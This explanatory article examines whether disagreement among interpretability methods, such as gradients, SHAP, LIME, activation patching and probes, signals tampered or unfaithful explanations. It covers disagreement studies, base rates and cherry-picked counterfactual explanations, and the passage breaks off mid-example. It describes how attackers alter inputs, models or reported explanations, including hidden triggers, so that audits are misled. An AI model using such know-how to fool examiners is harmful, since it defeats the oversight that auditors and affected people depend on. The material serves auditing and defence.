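# Disagreement among interpretability methods as a signal of tampering or unfaithfulness

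## What the four families of methods measure

Interpretability methods are procedures for finding out why a machine-learning model produced a particular output. Some score the parts of an input, such as the pixels of a photograph or the words of a sentence. Others examine activations, the numbers a neural network computes between its input and its output. Auditors and developers use both kinds to check whether a model relies on something it shouldn't.

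An examiner who runs several methods on one model will often get conflicting results. For example, one method may rank a word at the top of its list while another ranks it near the bottom. Somebody may have altered the model or the input to make a method mislead, or one of the methods may describe the model badly. Every method may also be working correctly but measuring a different quantity. The examiner has to rule out this last explanation before treating a conflict as evidence of tampering or unfaithfulness, and that requires knowing what each method computes.

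Most of the methods here produce attributions. An attribution is a score for each input feature or internal component, saying how much it contributed to one output. The methods fall into four families according to the operation they rest on: gradients, perturbation, activation patching and probing. One small function is enough to show how they come apart:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + x_1 x_2$$

The output is 2 at the input (1, 1) and 0 at (0, 0), which will serve as the baseline (the input that represents the absence of both features). Since f(1, 0) = 1 and f(0, 1) = 0, x₂ has no effect unless x₁ is also present. An attribution has to divide the output of 2 between the features. One unit clearly belongs to x₁, but the other appears only when both features are present, and the function doesn't determine how to assign it.

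### Gradient methods

A gradient method scores a feature by how fast the output changes for a tiny change in that feature. The plain gradient is the partial derivative, and gradient × input multiplies it by the feature's value:

$$\phi_i = \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i} \qquad\qquad \phi_i = x_i \,\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

In the example, the derivatives are 1 + x₂ and x₁, which equal 2 and 1 at (1, 1). Multiplying each derivative by its input leaves it unchanged because both inputs equal 1. The scores add up to 3, although the output is 2, because each feature receives full credit for the shared unit.

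The slope at a single point can also miss almost all of a feature's effect. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the mathematics behind these scores, gives the example f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x). Moving x from 0 to 1 raises the output by about 0.993, but the slope at x = 1 is only about 0.034 because the curve has flattened out. This is usually called saturation.

Integrated gradients avoids the problem by adding up slopes along a straight path from the baseline x′ to the input x:

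$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

On the flattened curve, integrated gradients returns the full 0.993. On the two-feature function, the path runs through the points (α, α), where the slopes are 1 + α and α, so the integrals are 1.5 and 0.5. These sum to 2, exactly the function's change from the baseline. This property, called completeness, holds for any function that is differentiable along the path. Here the method splits the shared unit equally between the two features.

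The split depends on the baseline, though. For the same model and input, integrated gradients gives attributions of 0 and 1 from a baseline of (1, 0), but 2 and 0 from a baseline of (0, 1).

### Perturbation methods

A perturbation method removes or alters features and records how the output changes. Occlusion, the simplest such method, replaces one feature with its baseline value and takes the difference in output.

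$$\phi_i = f(x) - f(x \text{ with feature } i \text{ set to its baseline value})$$

Removing x₁ takes the output from 2 to 0, a score of 2. Removing x₂ takes it from 2 to 1, a score of 1. These scores match the gradient's only because the function is a straight line in each feature when the other stays fixed, so a tiny step and a full step have the same slope. On the flattened curve, occlusion gives 0.993 and the gradient gives 0.034.

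SHAP borrows the Shapley value from game theory, where it divides a joint payoff among players. Write v(S) for the model's output when only the features in the set S are present, and d for the number of features in the full set N. Then

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

A feature's Shapley value is the average amount it adds when the features are brought in one at a time, taken over all possible orders. With two features there are two orders. If x₁ comes first, it adds 1, and x₂ then adds 1. If x₂ comes first, it adds 0, and x₁ then adds 2. The averages are 1.5 for x₁ and 0.5 for x₂, the same as with integrated gradients.

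SHAP has to fill in the features that aren't "present", because a model needs a value for every feature. Suppose the data contain only the inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1), equally often. Interventional SHAP fills in a missing feature with a random draw from the data, regardless of the other feature's value, and gives 0.75 and 0.25. Conditional SHAP averages only over data that match the features already present, and gives 0.5 and 0.5. People call both results "the SHAP value". The interventional version also has to evaluate f at (1, 0) and (0, 1), which never occur in this data. Such off-data inputs, which are unlike anything the model receives in use, matter a good deal when somebody has a reason to mislead the examiner.

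LIME switches features on and off many times, queries the model on each altered version, and fits a simple linear model g to the answers. Writing z for a pattern of on and off switches and f(z) for the model's output on the resulting input, it minimizes

$$\sum_{z} \pi(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z)\big)^2 + \Omega(g)$$

where π gives more weight to versions close to the original and Ω penalizes a complicated g. The coefficients of g are the attributions. Take all four on-off patterns of the example and leave out the penalty. If every pattern counts equally, LIME returns 1.5 and 0.5. If each removed feature halves a pattern's weight, it returns about 1.67 and 0.67. As the weight per removed feature shrinks toward zero, the scores approach 2 and 1. So a single setting, which the examiner picks, carries LIME all the way from SHAP's answer to occlusion's.

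### Activation patching

Activation patching works inside the model. The experimenter runs the model on one input, replaces an internal activation a with the value a′ that it took on another input, lets the rest of the computation proceed, and measures the effect:

$$\text{effect} = f(x) - f\big(x \mid \mathrm{do}(a = a')\big)$$

The "do" comes from causal inference and marks a value that someone has set from outside. In the example, suppose the model computes f in steps, with one unit u = x₁, another unit h = x₁x₂, and the output u + h. If we run the model on (1, 1) but give h the value it has on (0, 0), which is 0, the output drops from 2 to 1, so h has an effect of 1. Patching u the same way also gives 1. These scores belong to components, and there is no correct way to match them to the 2 and 1, or the 1.5 and 0.5, that other methods assign to the inputs x₁ and x₂.

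In a language model, the component might be an attention head, one of the parallel units that move information between words. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026), a paper on what causal claims interpretability results can support, describes a standard test in which the model must complete a sentence with the right person's name. The experimenter replaces one head's activation with its activation from a run where the names are swapped, then checks whether the answer moves toward the other name. If it does, the head contributes to the behavior on the tested prompts. Replacing another head's activation might have produced the same shift, so the experiment doesn't show that this head is the only mechanism.

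Redundancy can also make patching miss a real dependence. If the toy model has a spare copy of h and the output uses whichever copy is larger, patching either copy alone changes nothing, even though the model depends on the product.

Unlike the input-scoring methods, patching also depends on how a model is built. If a model computed the same function in the form x₁ · (1 + x₂), it would have no unit h to patch. Sarpong and Commey list "implementation invariance" among the properties one might want from an attribution, meaning that two models that compute the same function receive the same scores. Gradients, integrated gradients, occlusion and SHAP all have this property, but patching cannot, because it examines the implementation itself. Rearranging a model's internals without changing its function could therefore change a patching result while every gradient stays the same.

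### Probes

A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property from a model's internal activations. The common version is logistic regression,

$$\hat{y} = \sigma(w^\top a + b)$$

where a is the vector of activations, w and b are learned from labeled examples, and σ squashes the result into a probability. A probe yields an accuracy over a whole dataset and no score for any single output, so it has no entry to contribute at (1, 1).

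If we add a third unit, c = x₂, to the toy model and give it an output weight of zero, a probe on c recovers x₂ perfectly. Patching c has no effect, because nothing downstream depends on it. In the dataset where x₁ and x₂ are always equal, a probe on u alone also recovers x₂ without error, even though u isn't computed from x₂.

Something similar happens in real networks. Joshi and colleagues recount that linear probes on the language model BERT identify parts of speech with more than 97% accuracy. They also recount that when Elazar and colleagues (2021) removed the information such probes use, BERT's performance at predicting words barely dropped. BERT therefore seems to have relied little on this information, even though probes could decode it.

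### Correct methods, different numbers

Here are the results for the input (1, 1), with (0, 0) as the baseline unless the row says otherwise.

| Method | x₁ | x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient; gradient × input | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline (1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Occlusion | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| SHAP, single baseline | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| SHAP, interventional, on the paired data | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1 |
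| SHAP, conditional, on the paired data | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| LIME, all patterns equal | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| LIME, weight halved per removed feature | 1.67 | 0.67 | 2.33 |
| Activation patching | scores u and h: 1 each | | 2 |
| Probe | no score for a single input | | |

Nobody has tampered with anything here, and no row contains a mistake. The rows don't even agree on which feature matters more.

Sarpong and Commey argue from examples like this that a disagreement between two attribution methods is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods share a baseline, a path, a perturbation distribution and a definition of absence. Otherwise it "reflects the choices, not the model." This is a sound warning, but it is too strong if taken literally. If f were a plain weighted sum, then gradient × input, integrated gradients, occlusion, single-baseline SHAP and unpenalized LIME would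 all return identical scores from a zero baseline. They disagree on x₁ + x₁x₂ because of the product term. The gap between 2 and 1.5 is therefore evidence that the model's features interact, though not evidence about honesty.

Their procedure for investigating a conflict is more useful than the principle. The investigator checks that both methods explain the same output number and divide the input into the same features, compares the methods' baselines and how they define a feature's absence, and measures each method's numerical error against a slower, more exact run. The conflict should be reported as real only if it survives these checks. The procedure covers methods that score inputs. When other methods disagree, such as a probe and a patching experiment, the investigator has to ask what kind of claim each result can support.

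### What kind of evidence each family gives

Joshi and colleagues approach that question through the "causal ladder" of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The lowest rung covers associations (whether A goes along with B), the middle rung covers interventions (whether changing A changes B), and the top rung covers counterfactuals (whether changing A would have changed B for this very input). Evidence from one rung is not enough to support a claim on a higher one. For each family of methods, they name the implicit estimand, meaning the quantity the method estimates, which may differ from what its users hope to learn. The table below adapts their account to the four families and adds the access an examiner needs.

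| Family | What it implicitly estimates | Kind of evidence | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients | Sensitivity of the output at one input, or contribution relative to a chosen baseline | Slopes | The model's derivatives |
| Perturbation | Contribution relative to a baseline or a set of perturbations that the analyst chose | Outputs on synthetic inputs | Inputs and outputs only |
| Activation patching | Effect on the output of replacing an internal state | Controlled interventions | Reading and overwriting activations |
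| Probing | Whether a simple boundary separates activations with a property from those without it | Labels and correlations | Reading activations, plus labeled examples |

They treat gradient and perturbation methods as one family and class its evidence as associational. This is debatable for occlusion, because their own list of interventions includes changing a prompt and observing the output, and occlusion does the same with an input. The classification makes more sense if the question is about the world that generated the data. Deleting "income" from a loan application shows how the model reacts, but not what would happen if the applicant lost a job.

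A fair number of apparent conflicts may come from wording. Joshi and colleagues collected 186 claims about the insides of models from 50 papers and compared the wording of each claim with the strength of its method. In 53.5% of the claims they could score, the wording allowed a stronger causal reading than the method supports. This figure is best read as "about half", because language models did most of the annotation and treating conventional phrases more leniently lowers it to 47%. One pattern they found was the use of the verb "encodes" to report a probing result. If one team writes that a model encodes a property and another finds by patching that the model ignores it, readers will see a contradiction, though both sets of measurements can be correct, as they were for the idle unit c.

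### Unfaithful explanations and tampered ones

If methods disagree even though they answer the same question, an explanation may be unfaithful or may have been tampered with, and the two are easy to confuse. An explanation is unfaithful if it inaccurately describes what the model computes. It is tampered with if someone deliberately changed an input, a model or a reported explanation to make the explanation misleading.

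Faithfulness has no single definition. Some researchers delete the highest-scoring features and measure how far the prediction falls. Others use infidelity, the average squared difference between the change in output that the scores predict and the actual change. In the toy function, which method is more faithful depends on whether the test removes features one at a time or together. Occlusion's scores of 2 and 1 exactly match the drops from removing each feature alone, while those of integrated gradients are each too low by half a unit. Removing both features lowers the output by 2, which integrated gradients correctly predicts and occlusion overestimates as 3.

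Some methods do badly even when no adversary is involved. Guided backpropagation, a gradient method that discards certain negative signals as they pass back through the network, produces sharp, convincing pictures of what an image classifier responded to. Sarpong and Commey report that Adebayo and colleagues replaced the classifier's learned weights with random numbers and got much the same pictures. Because the pictures hardly depend on what the model learned, they can't explain much about it.

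For tampering, Baniecki and Biecek (2023), in *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence*, start from a compact condition. Let g(f, x) be the explanation of model f at input x. An attacker replaces x with x′ such that

$$g(f, x) \neq g(f, x') \quad \text{while} \quad f(x) \approx f(x')$$

One condition describes attacks in which the explanation changes while the prediction stays about the same. A corresponding condition covers attackers who replace the model. The survey sorts ten kinds of deliberate attack by what the attacker changes (data, model or explanation), and not all of them keep the prediction stable while changing the explanation. In one, a hidden trigger in the input changes the prediction but not the explanation, so nothing looks wrong.

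Tampering and unfaithfulness need different tests because attribution scores don't directly measure intent. If someone alters an image to produce a strange heatmap, the gradient at that image is still the exact slope of the model there, so the explanation may well pass a faithfulness test even though it misleads the viewer. The same test may fail an explanation because of saturation or an unsuitable baseline, even when nobody has tampered with the model or the explanation. Disagreement between methods is ambiguous for the same reason, and an examiner needs further evidence to conclude that someone tampered, such as an untouched copy of the model or the original image.

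### What a manipulator may control

How much further evidence is available depends on what the manipulator can access. Noppel (2026) distinguishes four kinds of access in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Adversarial Environments*.

A manipulator with access to the **input** changes the image, text or record that the model receives, usually limiting the change so that it is hard to notice. The model itself has not been tampered with. An examiner who has the model can run any method on the suspect input, and on other inputs for comparison.

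A manipulator with access to the training data acts indirectly, by planting or altering examples that somebody else then trains the model on. This is a familiar way to corrupt predictions, but its use against explanations is largely unexplored, according to Noppel.

A manipulator with access to the model can change its weights or even replace it with a model of a different design. The altered model normally has to be about as accurate as an unmanipulated one, or make nearly the same predictions as the original, or a routine performance test would catch it. Whatever method the examiner uses, the results then come from the altered model.

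The last kind of access is to the **whole system** that produces predictions and reports explanations. The manipulator can take the prediction from one model and the explanation from another, or overwrite either. Noppel counts this among the most powerful positions but notes that it doesn't include all the others, since someone who controls a finished system may be unable to reach training data that another party holds. This is the hardest case for the examiner, because comparing methods requires running them, and someone who receives only the reported explanation can't do that.

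## How often methods disagree on ordinary models

An examiner running several methods on a model needs to know how much they are likely to disagree when nobody has tampered with it. Krishna, Han and colleagues measured this in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022; published in a journal in 2024). They interviewed data scientists, compared six methods on four datasets, and ran an online study of how people choose between conflicting explanations.

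### Six measures of agreement

Krishna and colleagues first asked 25 data scientists at three US companies, all of whom used attribution methods in their daily work, what they would call a disagreement. Twenty-two almost always ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results conflict. They considered two explanations to disagree if the top features differed, their order differed, or a feature had opposite signs. One participant described a past bankruptcy that counted toward a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another. All but one thought the raw scores could not be compared directly, because a LIME coefficient and a Shapley value are different quantities.

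The six measures that came out of these interviews therefore use only ranks and signs. Suppose two methods explain why a model approved a loan, and return these invented scores:

| Feature | Score in A | Rank in A | Score in B | Rank in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | +0.5 | 1 | −30 | 1 |
| Debt | −0.4 | 2 | −20 | 3 |
| Savings | +0.3 | 3 | +5 | 5 |
| Income | +0.2 | 4 | +25 | 2 |
| Job tenure | +0.1 | 5 | +10 | 4 |

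A feature's rank depends on the absolute value of its score. Four of the measures use only the top k features, and the examiner picks k. With k = 3, the top features are age, debt and savings in A, and age, income and debt in B.

| Measure | Definition | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of the top k that appears in both lists | 2/3 (age, debt) |
| Rank agreement | Share that appears in both lists at the same position | 1/3 (age) |
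| Sign agreement | Share that appears in both lists with the same sign | 1/3 (debt) |
| Signed rank agreement | Share that appears in both lists at the same position and with the same sign | 0 |
| Rank correlation | Spearman's coefficient over a chosen set of features, here all five | 0.5 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of feature pairs that both explanations put in the same order | 7/10 |

Spearman's coefficient is

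$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where n is the number of features and dᵢ is the difference between a feature's two ranks. Here the squared differences add up to 10, so ρ = 1 − 60/120 = 0.5. A value of 1 means identical order, −1 means reversed order, and unrelated orders average 0.

Agreement between these two explanations ranges from 0 to 0.7 depending on the measure, so an agreement score means little unless we know which measure produced it.

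### Results on tables, text and images

The comparison covered six methods, which form 15 pairs. Two are perturbation methods, LIME and KernelSHAP. KernelSHAP estimates SHAP values from a sample of feature combinations. The other four are gradient methods: the plain gradient, gradient × input, integrated gradients, and SmoothGrad, which averages the plain gradient over many slightly noisy copies of the input.

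| Data | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS: risk ratings of 4,937 criminal defendants, 7 features | Neural network | 14 of 15 method pairs had a negative rank correlation for multiple defendants |
| German Credit: 1,000 loan applicants, 20 features | Neural network, logistic regression | Similar pattern, with rank agreement lower than on COMPAS |
| AG_News: news sentences, each word a feature | LSTM, an older type of language network | Rank agreement mostly below 0.1 |
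| ImageNet photographs, scored by region | ResNet-18, an image classifier | Rank correlation of 0.90 between LIME and KernelSHAP |
| ImageNet photographs, scored by pixel | ResNet-18 | Rank correlation of 0.001 between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad |

On the tabular data, gradient methods disagreed with each other, so the conflicts didn't follow the boundary between gradient and perturbation methods. The plain gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient × input agreed strongly with integrated gradients, but methods from different pairs consistently disagreed. This is probably because the plain gradient and SmoothGrad measure a slope, while the other two methods multiply slopes by the feature's value or its distance from a baseline. A feature with a steep slope and a value near zero will rank high under the first pair and low under the second. This happens even in a model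 as simple as logistic regression.

Methods disagreed at least as much on the neural networks as on the logistic regressions. Random forests and gradient-boosted trees have no gradients, so only LIME and KernelSHAP could be used on them, and these two disagreed about equally on both. Krishna and colleagues suggest that complex models are harder to explain, so different methods make different mistakes. That may be part of the reason, but more complex models also usually have more curvature and more interactions between features. The interaction in the small function x₁ + x₁x₂ was enough to make methods disagree even though all of them were working correctly.

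Some of the numbers need a comparison with chance. On COMPAS, Krishna and colleagues compared the top five of only seven features. Two random rankings would share 71% of their top five on average and could never share fewer than three, so high feature agreement on this dataset is weak evidence that two methods agree on which features matter. The text result, a rank agreement just under 0.1, is low but above chance, since random orderings of a typical sentence of about 44 words would score around 0.02. Rank agreement is also a strict measure, because it counts a word that moves from fourth to fifth place as a complete miss. A softer version that gives partial credit for near misses produced higher agreement on COMPAS.

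On images, the perturbation methods (LIME and KernelSHAP) agreed with each other and the gradient methods didn't, but this doesn't show that perturbation methods are more consistent in general, because the two groups had different tasks. LIME and KernelSHAP scored ready-made regions, such as the outline of a dog, while the gradient methods ranked every pixel. Ranking a few large regions consistently is much easier than ranking tens of thousands of pixels. On the news sentences, where every method scored words, the gradient methods agreed with each other better than with LIME or KernelSHAP. KernelSHAP's average rank correlation with the other methods there was only 0.113, compared with 0.273 for LIME.

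### How people choose between conflicting explanations

In the online study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people pairs of explanations of the COMPAS neural network, choosing cases with strong disagreement. Participants judged the two explanations to disagree mostly or completely in 68% of answers, but because of that selection, the figure isn't an estimate of how common disagreement is.

When two methods conflicted and one was KernelSHAP, participants chose it 66.7% of the time, but they chose gradient × input only 7.0% of the time. About a third of their reasons concerned the method's theory or how recent it was, and another third concerned which explanation better matched intuition. Of the 14 participants who had met disagreements in their own work, half relied on rules of thumb such as "picking their favorite method", five had no clear approach, and two would measure how well each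 explanation fits the model. The first two groups, 12 people in total, make up the headline figure of 86% who use ad hoc heuristics or are unsure.

Intuition is an unreliable way to judge explanations when tampering is possible, because anyone who fakes an explanation will presumably make it look plausible, and a provider allowed to choose the method can report whichever result looks best.

### Earlier findings on text classifiers

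Earlier work had also found low agreement on text. In 2019 Jain and Wallace argued that attention weights, which control how much a language model draws on each word, don't explain its predictions, partly because the weights correlate weakly with other attributions. Other researchers then began to cite higher correlation with established methods as evidence that a new explanation was faithful. In *Order in the Court*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021) checked whether the established methods agree with each other.

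They ran LIME, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT (which compares each unit's activation with its value on a baseline input) and two approximations of SHAP on 500 texts from each of five datasets. They tested two kinds of network, a BiLSTM (which reads a text word by word in both directions) and DistilBERT (a small transformer). They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is the share of word pairs that two methods put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. In the loan example above, τ would be 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

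The average τ was 0.43 for the BiLSTM and 0.11 for DistilBERT. If there are no ties, a τ of 0.11 means that two methods order about 55% of word pairs the same way, compared with 50% by chance. On a dataset of sentences from movie reviews, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT had an average τ of 0.87 on the BiLSTM but only 0.05 on DistilBERT, although the two networks were about equally accurate (83% and 84%). An examiner who treated the BiLSTM's results as normal would find DistilBERT's very suspicious.

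A follow-up, *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (2022), reports the same weak correlations on DistilBERT, except for two pairs of methods in which one builds on the other's algorithm. Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP are both meant to approximate Shapley values, but Neely and colleagues measured an average τ of 0.28 between them.

Neely and colleagues concluded that researchers should stop grading explanations by their agreement with other explanations. Several rankings can be equally faithful to the same model. For example, if two words contradict each other and the model responds to the contradiction, there is no correct answer about which word matters more to the model. Grading by agreement will underrate methods that rank the two words differently.

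### Innocent causes of disagreement

Some disagreement is unavoidable because no attribution method can satisfy every reasonable requirement at once. Much of the rest comes from a few sources unrelated to tampering.

The choice of **baseline** is the most familiar source of disagreement. Sarpong and Commey cite work by Sturmfels and colleagues in which two runs of integrated gradients on the same model and input, one with a baseline of zeros and one with a baseline of average values, could disagree about the sign of most features. Constant baselines can also miss features the model uses. If the baseline is a black image, integrated gradients gives every black pixel a score of zero, even if the model relies on that pixel being black.

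The same problem arises within a single perturbation method. Schlegel and Hänsch (2026), in *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI*, studied a network that finds flooded areas in satellite radar images. They replaced one patch of an image at a time and recorded how the predicted probabilities changed. Changing only the size, shape and fill of the patches produced importance maps that in some cases contradicted one another. The fill is especially hard to choose for radar images because pixel values have a physical meaning. Calm water usually looks dark, so filling a patch with the darkest value may add apparent water instead of removing information.

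**Sampling noise** affects LIME and KernelSHAP, which query the model on a random selection of altered inputs, so two runs of the same method can give different explanations. Krishna and colleagues added samples until the explanations stopped changing much, which took 2,000 samples per explanation on the tabular data, so noise probably explains little of the disagreement they found. An examiner who uses fewer samples can expect more noise.

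**Interactions and correlated features** are harder to remove, because they belong to the model and the data. Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026), in *GRANITE*, illustrate both with one function:

$$f(X) = 3X_1X_2 + X_3 + 2X_4$$

X₁ varies around zero. X₂ and X₃ are each +1 or −1 with equal probability. X₄ varies around the value of X₃, so X₃ and X₄ tend to move together.

When X₁ and X₂ both equal 1, a method that fixes X₁ and averages over everything else gives X₁ a score of 0, because the two values of X₂ cancel out. A method that starts from the complete input and removes X₁ gives 3. SHAP splits the interaction between the two variables and gives 1.5. But if the examiner considers only cases in which X₂ is 1, the first term becomes 3X₁, and all three methods give 3.

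Correlation between X₃ and X₄ causes a different kind of disagreement. When X₄ equals 1, a method that ignores the correlation gives X₄ a score of 2. A method that accounts for it adds the average value of X₃ in such cases, about 0.76, for a score of 2.76. Once X₃ is fixed, X₄ provides no further information about it, and the two scores are equal. The gap can be much larger. Sarpong and Commey describe a theorem by Janzing and colleagues showing that the interventional and conditional Shapley values of perfectly correlated features can differ by an arbitrary factor.

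### Looking for regions where explanations agree

GRANITE is an algorithm that searches for such regions automatically. For two explanations φ₁ and φ₂, it measures the disagreement in a region Ω as the average total difference between their scores:

$$R(\Omega) = \mathbb{E}_{x \in \Omega}\Big[\sum_i \ell\big(\phi_1(i) - \phi_2(i)\big)\Big]$$

Here ℓ is, for instance, the square or the absolute value. The algorithm tries splitting the data on one feature at a time, recomputes both explanations for each part using only that part's data, and keeps the split that reduces the disagreement most. It then repeats this within each part.

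Herbinger and colleagues tested this on hourly bicycle rentals in Washington, with three types of model and several pairs of explanations. After three rounds of splitting, which produce at most eight regions, 2% to 16% of the original disagreement remained. One important split was between working days and other days. People rent bicycles at rush hour on working days and in the afternoon on other days, so no single estimate of the hour's effect could fit both, and methods that averaged over the two in different ways were bound to disagree.

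When two methods disagree, an examiner can try splitting the data into regions. If the conflict disappears after a sensible split, such as by working days, it has a good innocent explanation. A conflict that remains is harder to interpret. Effects that change smoothly may need many regions before the explanations agree, and the theory covers only methods that remove features, so it doesn't apply to a conflict between a plain gradient and SHAP. The experiments also used only ordinary models, so they don't show whether splitting would hide a conflict caused by tampering.

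Keeping the method fixed and comparing the suspect model with a trusted one also has an error rate. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compares pairs of models that made the same prediction, across 20 datasets. In 76.8% of these pairs, at least one of the top three features differed, and in 8.0% the models had no top feature in common. For 200 people in a census dataset, a logistic regression and a tree-based model predicted the same income bracket, but the top three features differed in 99.5% of cases. Two untampered models can reach the same prediction in different ways, and faithful explanations of them should then differ.

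### Four steps for investigating a conflict

Sarpong and Commey's procedure for such conflicts is to match the outputs and features, compare the baselines and definitions of absence, measure the numerical error, and report a disagreement only if it remains after these checks.

Many of the conflicts that Krishna and colleagues measured would drop out if the comparison were limited to methods that use the same features and baseline. The ImageNet results for regions and for pixels use different features. KernelSHAP depends on a baseline and a plain gradient has none, so Sarpong and Commey remark that it would be strange if the two agreed. It would be more telling if one method, with identical settings, ranked the features differently from one run to the next, because that would show that the method itself is unstable.

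The protocol is a good filter, but it doesn't remove every disagreement that has an innocent cause. On the function x₁ + x₁x₂, occlusion and single-baseline SHAP explain the same output, use the same features, define absence in the same way and have no numerical error. Yet occlusion gives x₁ a score of 2 and SHAP gives it 1.5, because they handle the interaction differently. An examiner who followed the four steps exactly would report a substantive disagreement about a model that nobody had tampered with. It would make sense to add a check for interactions, for example by splitting the data as GRANITE does.

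Tools for this kind of follow-up are starting to appear. Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues (2026), in *XALIGN*, built an interface that displays two versions of SHAP, LIME and the decision rules of a random forest side by side, so that users can investigate contradictions with their own knowledge of the subject. Three specialists found it useful for avoiding too much trust in a prediction. This is encouraging, but the test was very small.

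### Why the base rate matters

Suppose an examiner treats strong disagreement between methods as a sign of tampering. In a hypothetical set of 10,000 models, someone has tampered with 100. The methods disagree strongly on 80% of those 100 and on 20% of the rest.

| | Tampered | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 80 | 1,980 | 2,060 |
| No alarm | 20 | 7,920 | 7,940 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

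Only 80 of the 2,060 alarms are correct, so an alarm means about a 4% chance of tampering:

$$P(\text{tampered} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{0.01 \times 0.8}{0.01 \times 0.8 + 0.99 \times 0.2} \approx 0.039$$

An alarm still raises the probability nearly fourfold, which may justify a closer look but is far from enough to support an accusation. If there is no alarm, the probability falls from 1% to about 0.25%.

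Tampering would be more likely after an alarm if there were more reason to suspect the model beforehand or if false alarms were rarer. If 20% of the models from a certain source were tampered with, the same alarm would mean a 50% chance of tampering. Alternatively, if checks like the four steps cut the false alarm rate from 20% to 2% without missing more of the tampered models, an alarm would mean a 29% chance. The false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.8% for that chance to reach 50%.

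A crude rule may raise false alarms more than 20% of the time. Krishna and colleagues count a rank correlation below 0.5 as a non-trivial disagreement. That threshold would flag an ordinary news classifier, on which KernelSHAP's average correlation with the other methods was 0.113. Running more methods raises the false-alarm rate further if any single conflict is enough to trigger the alarm. With 15 pairs and a 20% chance of a false alarm on each, an ordinary model would trigger at least one alarm about 96% of the time if the pairs were independent. They aren't, so the true figure would be lower.

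A fixed threshold is therefore a bad idea. The examiner would do better to run the same pair of methods, with the same settings, on several honest models with the same design and similar training data, and check whether the suspect model falls outside their range. On movie reviews, a τ of 0.05 between integrated gradients and DeepLIFT would be unusual for a BiLSTM, where τ is typically around 0.87, but it is the average for DistilBERT.

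## When the provider chooses the explanation or the model

A rejected loan applicant can't compare explanation methods, because the bank usually provides only one explanation and chooses which one. The bank can mislead the applicant without altering the model or the data. It can run many methods and pass on the most convenient result, or train several accurate models and deploy the one whose explanations look best.

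### Eight explanations for one rejected applicant

Much of the research on this problem concerns counterfactual explanations, which describe a change to the input that would have changed the model's decision, for example "if your income had been €5,000 higher, you would have received the loan". The algorithms that generate them search for small changes but define "small" differently. Some minimize the number of changed features or the total distance from the original input, while others search for a realistic result.

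Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou (2023), in *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*, illustrate the consequences with one rejected applicant from the Australian Credit dataset, which has 14 features. They list eight counterfactuals from different algorithms and settings:

| Algorithm | Features changed | Which ones |
|---|---|---|
| SEDC | 1 | Bank account |
| DiCE | 1 | Other investments |
| CBR | 2 | Bank account, residence time |
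| NICE (four settings) | 4, 5, 7 and 8 | Always residence time, employment time and savings; sometimes age, job status and others |
| WIT | 14 | All of them, including sex |

They conclude that switching algorithms can bring every feature into the explanation. That is true here, but only because WIT changes every feature. Sex, time at bank, liability and account reference appear in no other row. Leaving a feature out is much easier, and it is all a bank needs to do to hide that it discriminates by sex. SEDC and DiCE each change a different single feature, so whichever feature the bank wants to hide, at least one of these two short explanations omits it.

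The pattern extends beyond one applicant. *Disagreement Amongst Counterfactual Explanations* (Brughmans, Melis and Martens, 2023) compared 12 methods on 40 datasets. The journal version, led by Brughmans and Melis, covers more than 192,000 explanations and reports that a malicious user can both include and exclude chosen features.

The provider may not need a second algorithm, because many algorithms have adjustable settings and some involve chance. It can rerun one algorithm until it gets an explanation that suits it. Each explanation is correct in that the change it describes would reverse the decision. Choosing one is therefore a borderline case of tampering, since the provider misleads people only by withholding the alternatives.

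Goethals and colleagues also describe how providers can benefit from choosing the explanation. A bank can avoid liability for discrimination, and a car manufacturer can blame an accident on the driver instead of the design. An employer can give useful advice to the candidates it prefers and tell older ones, in effect, that they would need to be younger, even if the model treats both groups alike. A company could also make money by telling applicants that their CVs lacked the programming language Python and placing an advertisement for a Python course next to the explanation.

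### A definition of cherry-picking

Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, make the idea precise. Let F be the set of models that the provider considers, 𝒜 the set of explanation methods, and A_f(x) the explanation that method A gives for model f at input x. The candidate explanations are

$$\mathcal{E}(x) = \{A_f(x) \mid f \in F,\ A \in \mathcal{A}\}$$

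A utility function u(x, e) scores each candidate e, and a fixed rule breaks ties, so that every candidate has a rank. A reported explanation is cherry-picked if

$$\text{rank}_x(e) > 1$$

In other words, the provider reported an explanation that wasn't the best by its own criterion. The definition doesn't mention intent, so a second-best explanation reported because of a software bug would also count.

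Their example is a 30-year-old woman with a temporary job and an income of €25,000, whose loan application the model rejects. Here are three of the five candidates:

| Change that would win approval | Features changed | Distance after scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Male, income €28,000 | 2 | 1.044 |
| Permanent job, income €26,000, age 31 | 3 | 1.025 |
| Permanent job, income €30,000, age 35 | 3 | 1.500 |

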